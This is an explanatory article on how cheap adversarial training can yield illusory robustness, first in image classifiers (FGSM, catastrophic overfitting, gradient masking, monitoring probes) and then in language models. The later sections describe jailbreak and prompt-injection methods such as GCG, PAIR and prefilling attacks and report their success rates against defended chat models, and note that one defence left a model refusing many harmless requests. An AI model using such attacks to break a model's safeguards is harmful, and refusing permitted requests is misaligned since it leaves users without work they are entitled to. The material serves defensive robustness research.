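# Detecting illusory robustness after cheap adversarial training

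## Cheap adversarial training and how its robustness can be false

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. The best-established defence is adversarial training, which attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly.

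Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because a good attack needs many passes through the network for every training image. People therefore train on attacks that need less computation. This sometimes works very well, but it can also produce a model that resists little besides the training attack. Such a model scores highly when the test attack resembles the training attack and close to zero against a stronger one. Its robustness is illusory because adversarial examples still exist, but the test attack that gave the high score was too weak or misdirected to find them.

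### The training problem and its price

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image with the correct label $y$, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from a set $S$ of allowed changes. In most of the image experiments below, $S$ contains every change that moves no colour value by more than the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ of its full range. The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for the worst allowed change, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's search for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst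 change.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so trainers approximate it. The cheapest approximation in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM computes how the loss responds to each colour value, keeps only the direction of the response, and moves every value by the whole budget in that direction. If the loss were a linear function of the image within the budget, no allowed change could do better. Since it isn't, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

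$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y))\big)$$

The operator $\Pi_S$ clips the result to the allowed budget. PGD-k means PGD with k steps. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. A careful evaluator runs it from several starting points and counts the image as a failure for the model if any run succeeds.

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one such pair per image, to update the weights. Training on PGD-k therefore needs k + 1 pairs and training on FGSM needs two, hence the rule of thumb that k attack steps make training take about k times as long. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that one pass over the training data took 105 seconds with PGD-7 and 25 seconds with FGSM, close to the expected ratio of eight to two.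 FGSM was still much faster in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a controlled comparison of more than twenty fast methods, where a full training run on one small image dataset took 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,996 seconds with FGSM.

The price difference buys something, though. Whatever attack $A$ the trainer uses, the change $\delta_A$ that it finds can't do more damage than the worst allowed change:

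$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta_A, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, which can happen in two ways. The weights can become truly robust, so that both sides fall. Or the weights can change so that the attack $A$ no longer works properly, in which case the left side falls, the right side stays high, and the gap between them grows. The training objective doesn't favour the first outcome over the second. The second outcome is hard to reach when training uses a many-step attack. It is much easier to reach with FGSM, because FGSM relies on the gradient at a single point, and the weights determine that gradient.

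Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large perturbation budget fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. With a smaller budget, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same inputs as PGD, which made FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

### One defence, four outcomes

For several years most researchers took results like these to mean that FGSM training doesn't work. Wong and colleagues retested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the same network several times with a budget of 8/255, varying only small details of the FGSM attack, and then attacked each model with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points.

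| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Training with FGSM from a zero start, the original method, produced a model with no measurable robustness. Starting the single step from a random point inside the budget raised PGD accuracy to 44.01% with no extra computation. A slightly longer step raised it a little more, but doubling the step from 8/255 to 16/255 returned PGD accuracy to 0.00%.

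Clean accuracy does not reveal this problem. The two failed models scored 85.18% and 86.05% on ordinary images, and the second score is the highest clean accuracy in the table.

Wong and colleagues suggested that the failing variants train the network on too narrow a range of examples. From a zero start, FGSM moves each colour value by the full budget or not at all, and a doubled step puts the result at the edge of the budget from nearly any start. A network can then become robust to changes at the edge but stay fragile to those between zero and the edge. Their PGD tests gave this some support. Successful changes against the collapsed models tended to lie between zero and the edge, whereas those against robust models lay mostly near the edge. The explanation is partial at best, and later work has found several others.

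Cheap adversarial training can produce real robustness. In Pan and Yao's benchmark of current methods, the best single-step methods reach about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a strong set of attacks, matching a good multi-step method in less than half its training time. But nearly identical training procedures can produce either a robust model or a falsely robust one, and the two look the same when tested with the attack used in training.

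### Catastrophic overfitting and gradient masking

The failed runs in the table did not fail from the beginning. For a while they gained real robustness, and then lost it within a couple of passes over the data. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting: the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training, while the model still repels the training attack. (Because the drop is so abrupt, a quick PGD test during training can catch it in time to rescue part of the robustness.)

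Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, defined catastrophic overfitting without relying on FGSM. A model trained on a weak attack has overfitted to it if accuracy under that attack suddenly jumps while accuracy under a stronger one suddenly drops, on both training and test images. In their FGSM run, this happened around epoch 13 of 200, where an epoch is one pass over the training data. Afterwards, the full-size FGSM step no longer fooled the model, but a shorter step in the same direction did, because a new decision boundary had formed part of the way along. They also found the collapse in training with a different one-step attack, so the sign step is not the only cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this sudden collapse from robust overfitting, in which robust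 accuracy declines gradually.

After six years of work on the problem, Pan and Yao still describe it as a central obstacle for fast methods. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained the plain FGSM method, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robustness to PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77%. This is a direct observation of the second outcome of the inequality above, in which the true worst case gets far worse while the training loss barely changes.

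The model ends up with a form of gradient masking, which means its gradients no longer lead an attacker to adversarial inputs that still exist. Pan's collapsed model had 86% robust accuracy under a three-step PGD attack at a stage when the ten-step version was breaking it.

Catastrophic overfitting and gradient masking often occur together, but the first is an event in training and the second is a property of a finished model. Masking comes in degrees. The collapsed models of Wong and colleagues resisted attacks that took a single gradient step but failed completely against attacks that took fifty. In other models, many of which never collapsed, masking defeats the fifty-step attacks too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks,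 in which the attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients. Seven relied on masking that came from their design, for instance from a processing step with no usable derivative or from random changes to the input. Attacks built to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

Masking can arise without any such design. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes networks that appear to learn it without any component that obviously causes it, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) examines the same question in models whose training adds noise to protect individual records. More recently, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing tests would have exposed significant masking in a then-new defence.

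A check that looks only for a sudden drop in accuracy under PGD will miss a model on which PGD itself fails to find adversarial inputs. SSAT, a fast method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, is a likely example. Its 51.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 looks healthy, but its accuracy is 38.3% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of stronger and more varied attacks. The difference is about five or six points for the best fast methods in the same table. SSAT's thirteen-point gap means that PGD-50 missed many adversarial inputs, though it does not prove masking, since AutoAttack is the stronger test for every model.

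### Attacks on language models

Attackers of language models try to get forbidden behaviour rather than a wrong label. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its developer's rules, typically by answering a harmful request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's interests.

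Words, unlike colour values, can't change by tiny amounts, so no small gradient step leads from one sentence to another. An attacker with access to the weights can get around this with an embedding-space attack. A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, called an embedding, and the attack changes those vectors directly, much as PGD changes pixels. This attack is strong and takes little compute, but the altered vectors may not correspond to any text that a user could type. A discrete attack searches over actual text, which is much slower.

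GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is the standard example. It starts from a harmful request with extra tokens attached and tries to make a compliant answer more probable. At each step it uses the gradient to guess which token replacements might help, runs the model on 512 candidates, and keeps the best one. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) counts 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for a single prompt at the usual 500 steps. This somewhat overstates what GCG needs, since it often succeeds in far fewer steps. By comparison, the PGD test of Wong and colleagues, with 50 steps from 10 starting points, needs at most 500 forward and 500 backward passes per image. PAIR, an alternative to GCG in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still takes up to about 60,000 forward passes per prompt, not counting the evaluation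 of the answers. Running such attacks on every training example would take too much compute, which is why several low-compute training methods for language models attack the embeddings.

The scoring also differs. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack goals for which the attack obtains the forbidden behaviour, replaces robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A lower attack success rate is better for the defender. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer counts as harmful, and judges' verdicts differ. When Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers, the success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. A defence can therefore look robust because the attack was weak or because the judge classified harmful answers as harmless.

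Language models also have no agreed counterpart to the 8/255 budget. Beyer and colleagues point out that the field has no consensus on how to measure the difficulty of breaking a language model, and that most research doesn't aim for true worst-case robustness, which would mean a model that doesn't misbehave on any input. In the formula at the start, the set $S$ is now everything a user could type.

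### When an attack fails

For very small networks, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly. Wong and colleagues did this for a handwritten-digit classifier trained using FGSM with a random start. Their solver either finds an adversarial input or proves that none exists. At a budget of 0.1, the model's accuracy was 97.53% under PGD and 96.8% by the exact calculation. PGD had missed adversarial inputs for less than one image in a hundred, so the model's robustness at that budget was real. The exact calculation was too large to finish in reasonable time at a budget of 0.3, or for networks for larger datasets such as CIFAR-10.

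Everywhere else, the evidence consists of successful and failed attacks. Athalye and colleagues observe that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. An attack can fail because no adversarial input exists or because the attack could not find one, and each method for detecting illusory robustness is a way to tell which.

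## Cheap adversarial training of language models

For language models, cheap adversarial training means attacking vectors instead of text. The standard methods still take about ten gradient steps, while the image methods that use the least compute take one.

When an image model is adversarially trained, the training attack searches the same set of changes as a real attacker, but less thoroughly. An attack on a language model's vectors searches only a small region around the original request, and most jailbreaks lie outside that region because they add or rewrite whole sentences. Even if training always found the strongest attack in the region, that would not limit what a text attack can do. Any protection against text attacks has to come from generalisation, and only experiments can show how much of it there is.

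### Training against text

R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence) is the compute-intensive baseline. It trains a language model against GCG, the text search described above. A full GCG run takes about 20 minutes per request on one GPU for a model with seven billion weights, so even R2D2 saves compute by spreading the search across weight updates. It keeps a pool of attack strings. Before each update, it picks a few, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and returns them to the pool. A string can accumulate many steps this way.

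Each weight update then lowers three losses. A "toward" loss makes a refusal more probable under attack, an "away" loss makes a particular harmful answer less probable, and a utility loss trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The utility loss only partly worked. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), tested an R2D2 version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. GCG succeeded on none of 40 harmful requests, against 75% for ordinary Zephyr. But the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful ones in its training data. Some of its apparent robustness was a habit of refusing commands. (It also stayed weak against attacks of another family, such as PAIR.)

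### Attacking the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues kept R2D2's three losses and replaced GCG with an attack on the embeddings. They call the method continuous adversarial training, or CAT; some of their figures label it C-AdvUL. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x_u,y_u)}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

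The three expressions are the toward, away and utility losses, where $f_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a fixed one-sentence refusal, $\hat y$ is a harmful answer stored with the request, and $(x_u,y_u)$ is an ordinary request with its answer. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to the request's embeddings that makes $\hat y$ most probable. It takes ten signed gradient steps, and in most runs it may move each token's vector by 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length. In early experiments the away loss tended to dominate and the models stopped answering harmless requests, so the final version caps the toward and away losses.

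A second method, CAPO, uses the same ten-step attack but needs no utility data. It minimises $(h - 1/2\beta)^2$, where

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training. The quantity $h$ measures how much more strongly the attacked model prefers the refusal to the harmful answer than the original model did without an attack. Training pushes this preference up to a fixed margin, set by $\beta$, and no further, which keeps the model close to the original.

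The attacks used in training matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B with CAPO but without any attack, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points, or one request in 40. With the ten-step attack, it fell from 70% to 17.5%.

R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the network to generate one adversarial example, while CAT needs 20. For a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, so R2D2 needs about 300 times as many as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT. The difference in cost is much smaller, partly because a GPU can process many of GCG's candidates in parallel. *MIXAT* (2025) puts the cost of training Zephyr-7B at $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

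### Hidden layers, paraphrases and reweighting

Latent adversarial training attacks the model's internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PGD to perturb these activations at four layers, each with its own budget. They hoped that perturbing activations, which represent more abstract features, would do more to remove a harmful capability than perturbing the input. Their jailbreak defence combines this attack with the embedding attack and takes nine times as many passes as refusal training without attacks.

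On Llama-3-8B, the combined defence cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, but refusal training without any attack already cut it to 3.9%. Adding the attack helped more against PAIR, whose success rate was 14.3% with refusal training alone and 3.3% with the combined defence. Using different requests and another judge, *MIXAT* measured a higher PAIR success rate of 20% on the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released.

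*MIXAT* introduces MixAT, which adds text rewriting to CAT's embedding attack. In about half of the training batches, a language model first rewrites the harmful requests using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The trainer then runs the embedding attack on the rewritten text, so the attack searches around text that an attacker might actually write.

Information-theoretic adversarial training changes neither the attack nor its number of steps. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, added it to CAT, CAPO and MixAT. The method, called WARDEN, replaces the plain average of the adversarial losses $L$ with

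$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{L}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

The exponential gives extra weight to the requests on which the attack does the most damage. The radius $r$ limits the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights (hence "information-theoretic"), and $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. When $\lambda+\kappa$ is large, the result is close to the ordinary average, and when it is small, the worst cases dominate.

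With WARDEN, CAPO's average attack success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 44.12% to 20.63%. That average covers direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN (a genetic search for jailbreak text) and GCG, but not PAIR, against which CAT had done badly on the same model. Reweighting also doesn't help when the ten-step attack misses a weakness, because the loss on that request is then low and WARDEN gives the request less weight.

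| Method | Inner attack | Steps | Cost | Attacks used in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | GCG on text | 5 per update, continued later | $192 | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and many others |
| CAT | Token embeddings | 10 | $20 | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, prompts full of compliant examples |
| CAPO | Token embeddings | 10 | 2.4 times CAT's passes | As for CAT |
| Latent adversarial training | Activations at four layers | Several (PGD) | $8 | Direct requests, prefilled answers, PAIR, AutoPrompt, GCG, many-example prompts with GCG |
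| MixAT | Embeddings of rewritten requests | 10, as in CAT | $11 | Direct requests, persuasive rewrites, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, GCG, human jailbreaks |
| WARDEN | That of the method it extends | Unchanged | Close to that method's | Direct requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN, GCG |

The dollar figures are *MIXAT*'s estimates for Zephyr-7B. Most of these evaluations use only 40 requests, so a single request changes a score by 2.5 percentage points and small differences between methods mean little.

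The resulting robustness could be illusory because a real attacker can take more steps than these training attacks, search over text instead of vectors, and aim for harmful answers that the training never used.

### Few steps against many

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of this kind, and the best evidence about it in language comes from text classifiers, which assign a label, such as "positive review", rather than generating text.

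In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews, using three existing methods that attack the embeddings with ten steps. The loss on attacked training reviews fell to zero within a few epochs, while the loss on test reviews under PGD-10 rose throughout training. Fresh ten-step attacks from new random starts still mostly failed on the training reviews, so Zhu and Rao concluded that the model had memorised its adversarial training data. When they ran the attack for more than ten steps, accuracy dropped sharply even on the training reviews.

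This is gradual robust overfitting rather than a sudden collapse. Extra steps in this test made the changes larger as well as better aimed, so the last result mixes the two effects. Even so, a training loss of zero was almost no indication of robustness on new text.

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the training attack to a single step. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, for 30 epochs, starting each attack in the direction that had worked on the same text in the previous epoch. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, BERT's accuracy on film reviews rose from 37.8% after 10 epochs to 70.8% after 30. A model that had collapsed during training would be unlikely to improve this much. TextFooler uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the result either.

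Yang and colleagues justify using a single step by arguing that it produces changes similar to those from several steps. On 1,000 reviews, the one-step and multi-step changes had the same sign in over 90% of their coordinates. But they measured this on models trained normally or with multi-step PGD. In image classifiers, single-step training can destroy the similarity, so it needs to be measured on the single-step model. They also didn't report attacking that model with many steps in embedding space, which would have been the closest equivalent of the PGD test for images.

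Larger models have had less testing. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) adversarially trained search models and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, using one gradient step from a random start. One reward model was built from a Llama model with three billion weights. Larger training budgets generally made the models harder to break by swapping words or tokens, with no sign of a collapse. But the gains were modest. A gradient-guided token search still succeeded against the reward model in 92.7% of cases, compared with 95.3% before, and needed 123 edits on average instead of 94. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 edits and warn that robustness can look misleadingly strong when the attacker gets fewer.

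The closest experiment on models that write text is a small one by Xhonneux and colleagues, who trained Gemma-2B using CAPO with one full-size step instead of ten. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, slightly more than with ten steps, but general ability also suffered somewhat more. The result is encouraging, but GCG was the only attack they tried on this model, and masking could have weakened it because it uses gradients to choose its candidates.

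Xhonneux and colleagues tested their ten-step models more directly by running the embedding attack for 100 steps within the training budget. The trained Gemma and Phi-3 models resisted better than the originals. When the attack could change the embeddings by any amount, its loss went to zero on every model, which they take as evidence against gradient masking. This shows that the gradients are useful to an attacker with no budget, but it doesn't show that they lead to the worst change within the budget.

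There appear to be no published reports of catastrophic overfitting in a generative language model, but this is only weak evidence that it can't happen. Recognising a collapse by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's definition requires tracking two attacks during training, and the published results of the one-step Gemma experiment include only a final GCG score. The language model training runs are also short. A CAPO run attacks about 23,000 examples in total, whereas Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's image classifier was trained on roughly 600,000 attacked images before it collapsed. The comparison is loose because the language model is already trained at the start, but a longer single-step run might collapse.

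### Vectors against text

Researchers have measured this gap best, and it depends heavily on the text attack. *MIXAT* gives success rates for four models without a defence, after CAT and after MixAT:

| Model | GCG: none | GCG: CAT | GCG: MixAT | PAIR: none | PAIR: CAT | PAIR: MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
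| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 97.5% | 65.0% | 2.5% |

CAT protects well against GCG, although it never trains on the strings GCG produces. It helps much less against PAIR, and on Llama-3-8B it doesn't help against PAIR at all. Anyone who tested these models with GCG alone would have greatly overestimated their robustness.

There are two possible explanations, and the results in the table fit both. One is that PAIR rewrites the whole request and so ends up far from the region that CAT defends. The other is gradient masking, a standard suspicion when an attack without gradients, such as PAIR, beats one that uses them. MixAT's success supports the first explanation, since training with the same embedding attack works much better when the attack starts from rewritten text. But training on rewritten text alone isn't enough.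 Against a version of Zephyr trained only on the persuasive rewrites, PAIR succeeded on 15% of requests and GCG on 55%. MixAT still failed on 15% of requests when the attacker could choose the best of all seven attacks.

Xhonneux and colleagues had been more hopeful. They reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and proposed using continuous attacks to estimate robustness to text attacks with little compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, all of them Gemma models trained with CAPO. The correlation was also measured with GCG, the attack to which robustness carries over best.

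*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers some theory for why continuous adversarial training can protect against text attacks. It studies models that learn a task from examples in their prompt, and derives a bound on their vulnerability to text attacks that falls as the perturbation radius in training grows. This is a reason to expect some protection, but it doesn't show how much a particular chatbot has.

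### One harmful answer against many

CAT makes one stored harmful answer less probable for each training request. But an attacker will accept any answer that does the harm, and there are many ways to write one. A model could learn to avoid the stored answers, and others that begin like them, while an attacker could still elicit different harmful answers.

GCG can easily miss this because it also works by making a chosen answer more probable. PAIR doesn't target a fixed wording, so its success against CAT may be partly due to that difference. It may equally be due to the way PAIR rewrites requests.

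The prefilling attack that Sheshadri and colleagues used comes closer. The attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there, which bypasses the defense if the model has only learned to begin with a refusal. On Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 48.8% to 6.8%, which was still the highest rate among the six attacks they tried.

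None of these evaluations isolates the effect of the attack's target answer. A direct test would run the ten-step embedding attack on the same requests, within the training budget, and change only the harmful target answer.

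## Tracking multi-step attack accuracy during training

Catastrophic overfitting barely shows in the training loss, and clean accuracy may even rise. Running a stronger attack at intervals during training usually exposes it. The check requires choosing which images to use, which attack to run, how often to run it, and how large a drop in accuracy counts as a collapse.

At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran PGD-5 from one random start on a single training minibatch of 128 images. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the model from before the drop. This check adds less than 1% to the computation of FGSM training.

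Early stopping recovered part of the robustness in both failed variants. Accuracy under the 50-step PGD test rose from 0.00% to 38.86% with a zero start and to 40.38% with the doubled step. Both scores are below the 44.01% that a random start achieved without early stopping. Clean accuracy fell from about 85% to 71% in both cases, probably because the stopped runs ended about two thirds of the way through, while the learning rate was still high. Networks usually gain a lot of accuracy as the learning rate falls towards zero.

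Training images are good enough for detecting collapse because a collapsed model fails on its own training data too. They are a poor choice for detecting robust overfitting, which appears only on new images. A validation set, which the model never trains on, can reveal both problems.

The number of images limits how small a drop the probe can detect. At 40% accuracy, a measurement on 128 images has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. A fall to zero is unmistakable, but even if the model hasn't changed, accuracy will drop by at least ten points from one random minibatch to another about one time in twenty.

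### Collapses between two checks

Measuring multi-step attack accuracy only once per epoch can miss a collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li et al. (2020) compared two 30-epoch runs of FGSM with a random start. In the per-epoch measurements, the first run collapsed around epoch 26 and the second seemed to stay robust. When they measured every ten batches over the last five epochs, they found that the second run had also collapsed but recovered within a few batches.

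Li and colleagues concluded that the random start works mainly by helping the model recover when its accuracy under PGD collapses. They tested this by removing the random start and training on PGD for a few batches whenever validation accuracy under PGD dropped. The model collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while ordinary random-start training with the same learning rates collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

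Li and colleagues' final method keeps the random start, which made collapses rarer, and checks robust accuracy on a random validation batch every 20 batches. If accuracy drops by more than ten points, the method switches to PGD-10 training for a period. The threshold is five points for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset on which robust accuracy is lower. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 48.43% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack after 28 minutes of training. A standard 30-epoch run of random-start FGSM reached 46.14% in 12 minutes, and training on PGD throughout reached 51.74% in 166 minutes. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as two to three times slower than FGSM, but Li and colleagues attribute the extra time to running more epochs.

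If their validation batches also contain 128 images, chance alone would trigger about one PGD spell per epoch. That wastes some time but shouldn't harm the model, so a sensitive trigger makes sense. It would make less sense for Wong and colleagues, who ended the run when the trigger fired.

A model that appears to have just recovered through PGD training may instead have overfitted to PGD. Li and colleagues tested one such model, which scored 40.22% under PGD-10, 39.41% under PGD-50, 41.05% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which maximises a different loss, and 38.68% under FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Because these scores are so close, overfitting to PGD is unlikely.

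Someone who only wants to know whether the finished model is robust can ignore a brief collapse halfway through training. But they need to run the probe on the exact weights that will be used, since training could end, or someone could save a checkpoint, during a collapse.

### A signal from an attack that mostly fails

The probe doesn't have to fool the model to be informative. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, used a two-step attack based on the Frank-Wolfe method, which averages full-size sign steps:

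$$\delta=(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon s_0+\gamma\,\varepsilon s_1$$

Here $s_0$ contains the signs of the gradient at the original image, $s_1$ contains the signs at the image that FGSM produces, and $\gamma$ is a fixed weight between zero and one. Where the two signs agree, the colour value moves by the whole budget. Where they disagree, the two steps partly cancel. The length of the change, relative to the greatest length the budget allows, is therefore

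$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}=\sqrt{1-\frac{4k}{d}\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

where $k$ of the image's $d$ colour values have changed sign. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts call this ratio the distortion. A low value means that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss one FGSM step away, which is what makes a single-step attack fail.

In one network trained with FGSM, distortion on 1,000 validation images was high at epoch 15, when the network was most robust, and fell to low values as it collapsed around epoch 23. More than 30% of the signs changed in collapsed models, compared with as few as 10% in more robust ones. Yet the two-step attack succeeded only 16% of the time, so its success rate alone would have suggested a robust model.

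Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used distortion to set the number of attack steps during training. They measured it on the first few batches of every epoch, then added two steps for the rest of the epoch if the average was below a threshold and halved the number of steps if it was above. One setting reached 45.09% accuracy under AutoAttack after 16.9 minutes of training, compared with 45.38% after 49.8 minutes for PGD-10 training. The threshold doesn't have to identify a collapse exactly, because adding steps unnecessarily mainly slows the rest of that epoch.

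The size of weight changes is another possible signal, and it can be measured without running an attack. In a run that Golgooni and colleagues followed, the weights in several layers changed far more than usual, but this happened in the same epoch as the collapse, so it gave no advance warning.

### One collapse at close range

Pan made the most detailed record of a collapse, using plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights $w$ together with a running average $\bar w$, which training updates after each batch:

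$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

The average mostly reflects the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs. Pan then attacked both models with PGD-10.

Before testing the averaged model, Pan recomputed the stored statistics that the network uses to rescale its internal signals, because statistics from one set of weights don't fit another. This was done on 4,096 training images. Without this step, the averaged model scores no better than chance, which is easy to mistake for a collapse.

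Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In the run that Pan describes in detail, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged model's accuracy under attack stayed between 44% and 46%. Pan repeated the training with a checkpoint every 25 batches and found that the drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

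A probe at the end of each epoch can therefore detect the drop only after it has happened. Pan looked for earlier signs in the per-epoch accuracy curves of eleven collapsed benchmark runs, but statistics of their fluctuations gave a warning in only three. (The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no better, though gradient directions measured every 50 batches did begin to change 200 to 300 batches ahead.)

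Choosing more fragile validation images didn't help either. About 16% of the images that the model initially classified correctly under attack failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The model had tended to be less confident in the correct class for these images. But when Pan tracked images separately by confidence, the alarm came no earlier than with the overall average.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

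Since the averaged model survived the collapse, Pan used it as a backup. After each epoch $t$, the method measures PGD-10 accuracy $p_t$ on 1,000 validation images and calculates how far it is below its best value so far:

$$g_t=\max_{s\le t}p_s-p_t$$

If $g_t$ exceeds a threshold, the method resets the model to the averaged weights and continues training. It waits three epochs between resets and allows five in total. The probe adds roughly 10% to the computation of plain FGSM training, but Pan and Yao's benchmark already requires the probe to choose the final checkpoint.

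Pan added this rule to a new single-step method that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Without resets, two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. With resets, all four ended robust, averaging 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and three never needed a reset.

Over 600 epochs of healthy training in past runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best. In every collapse, it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch. Pan therefore set the threshold at 8 points, near the middle of this gap.

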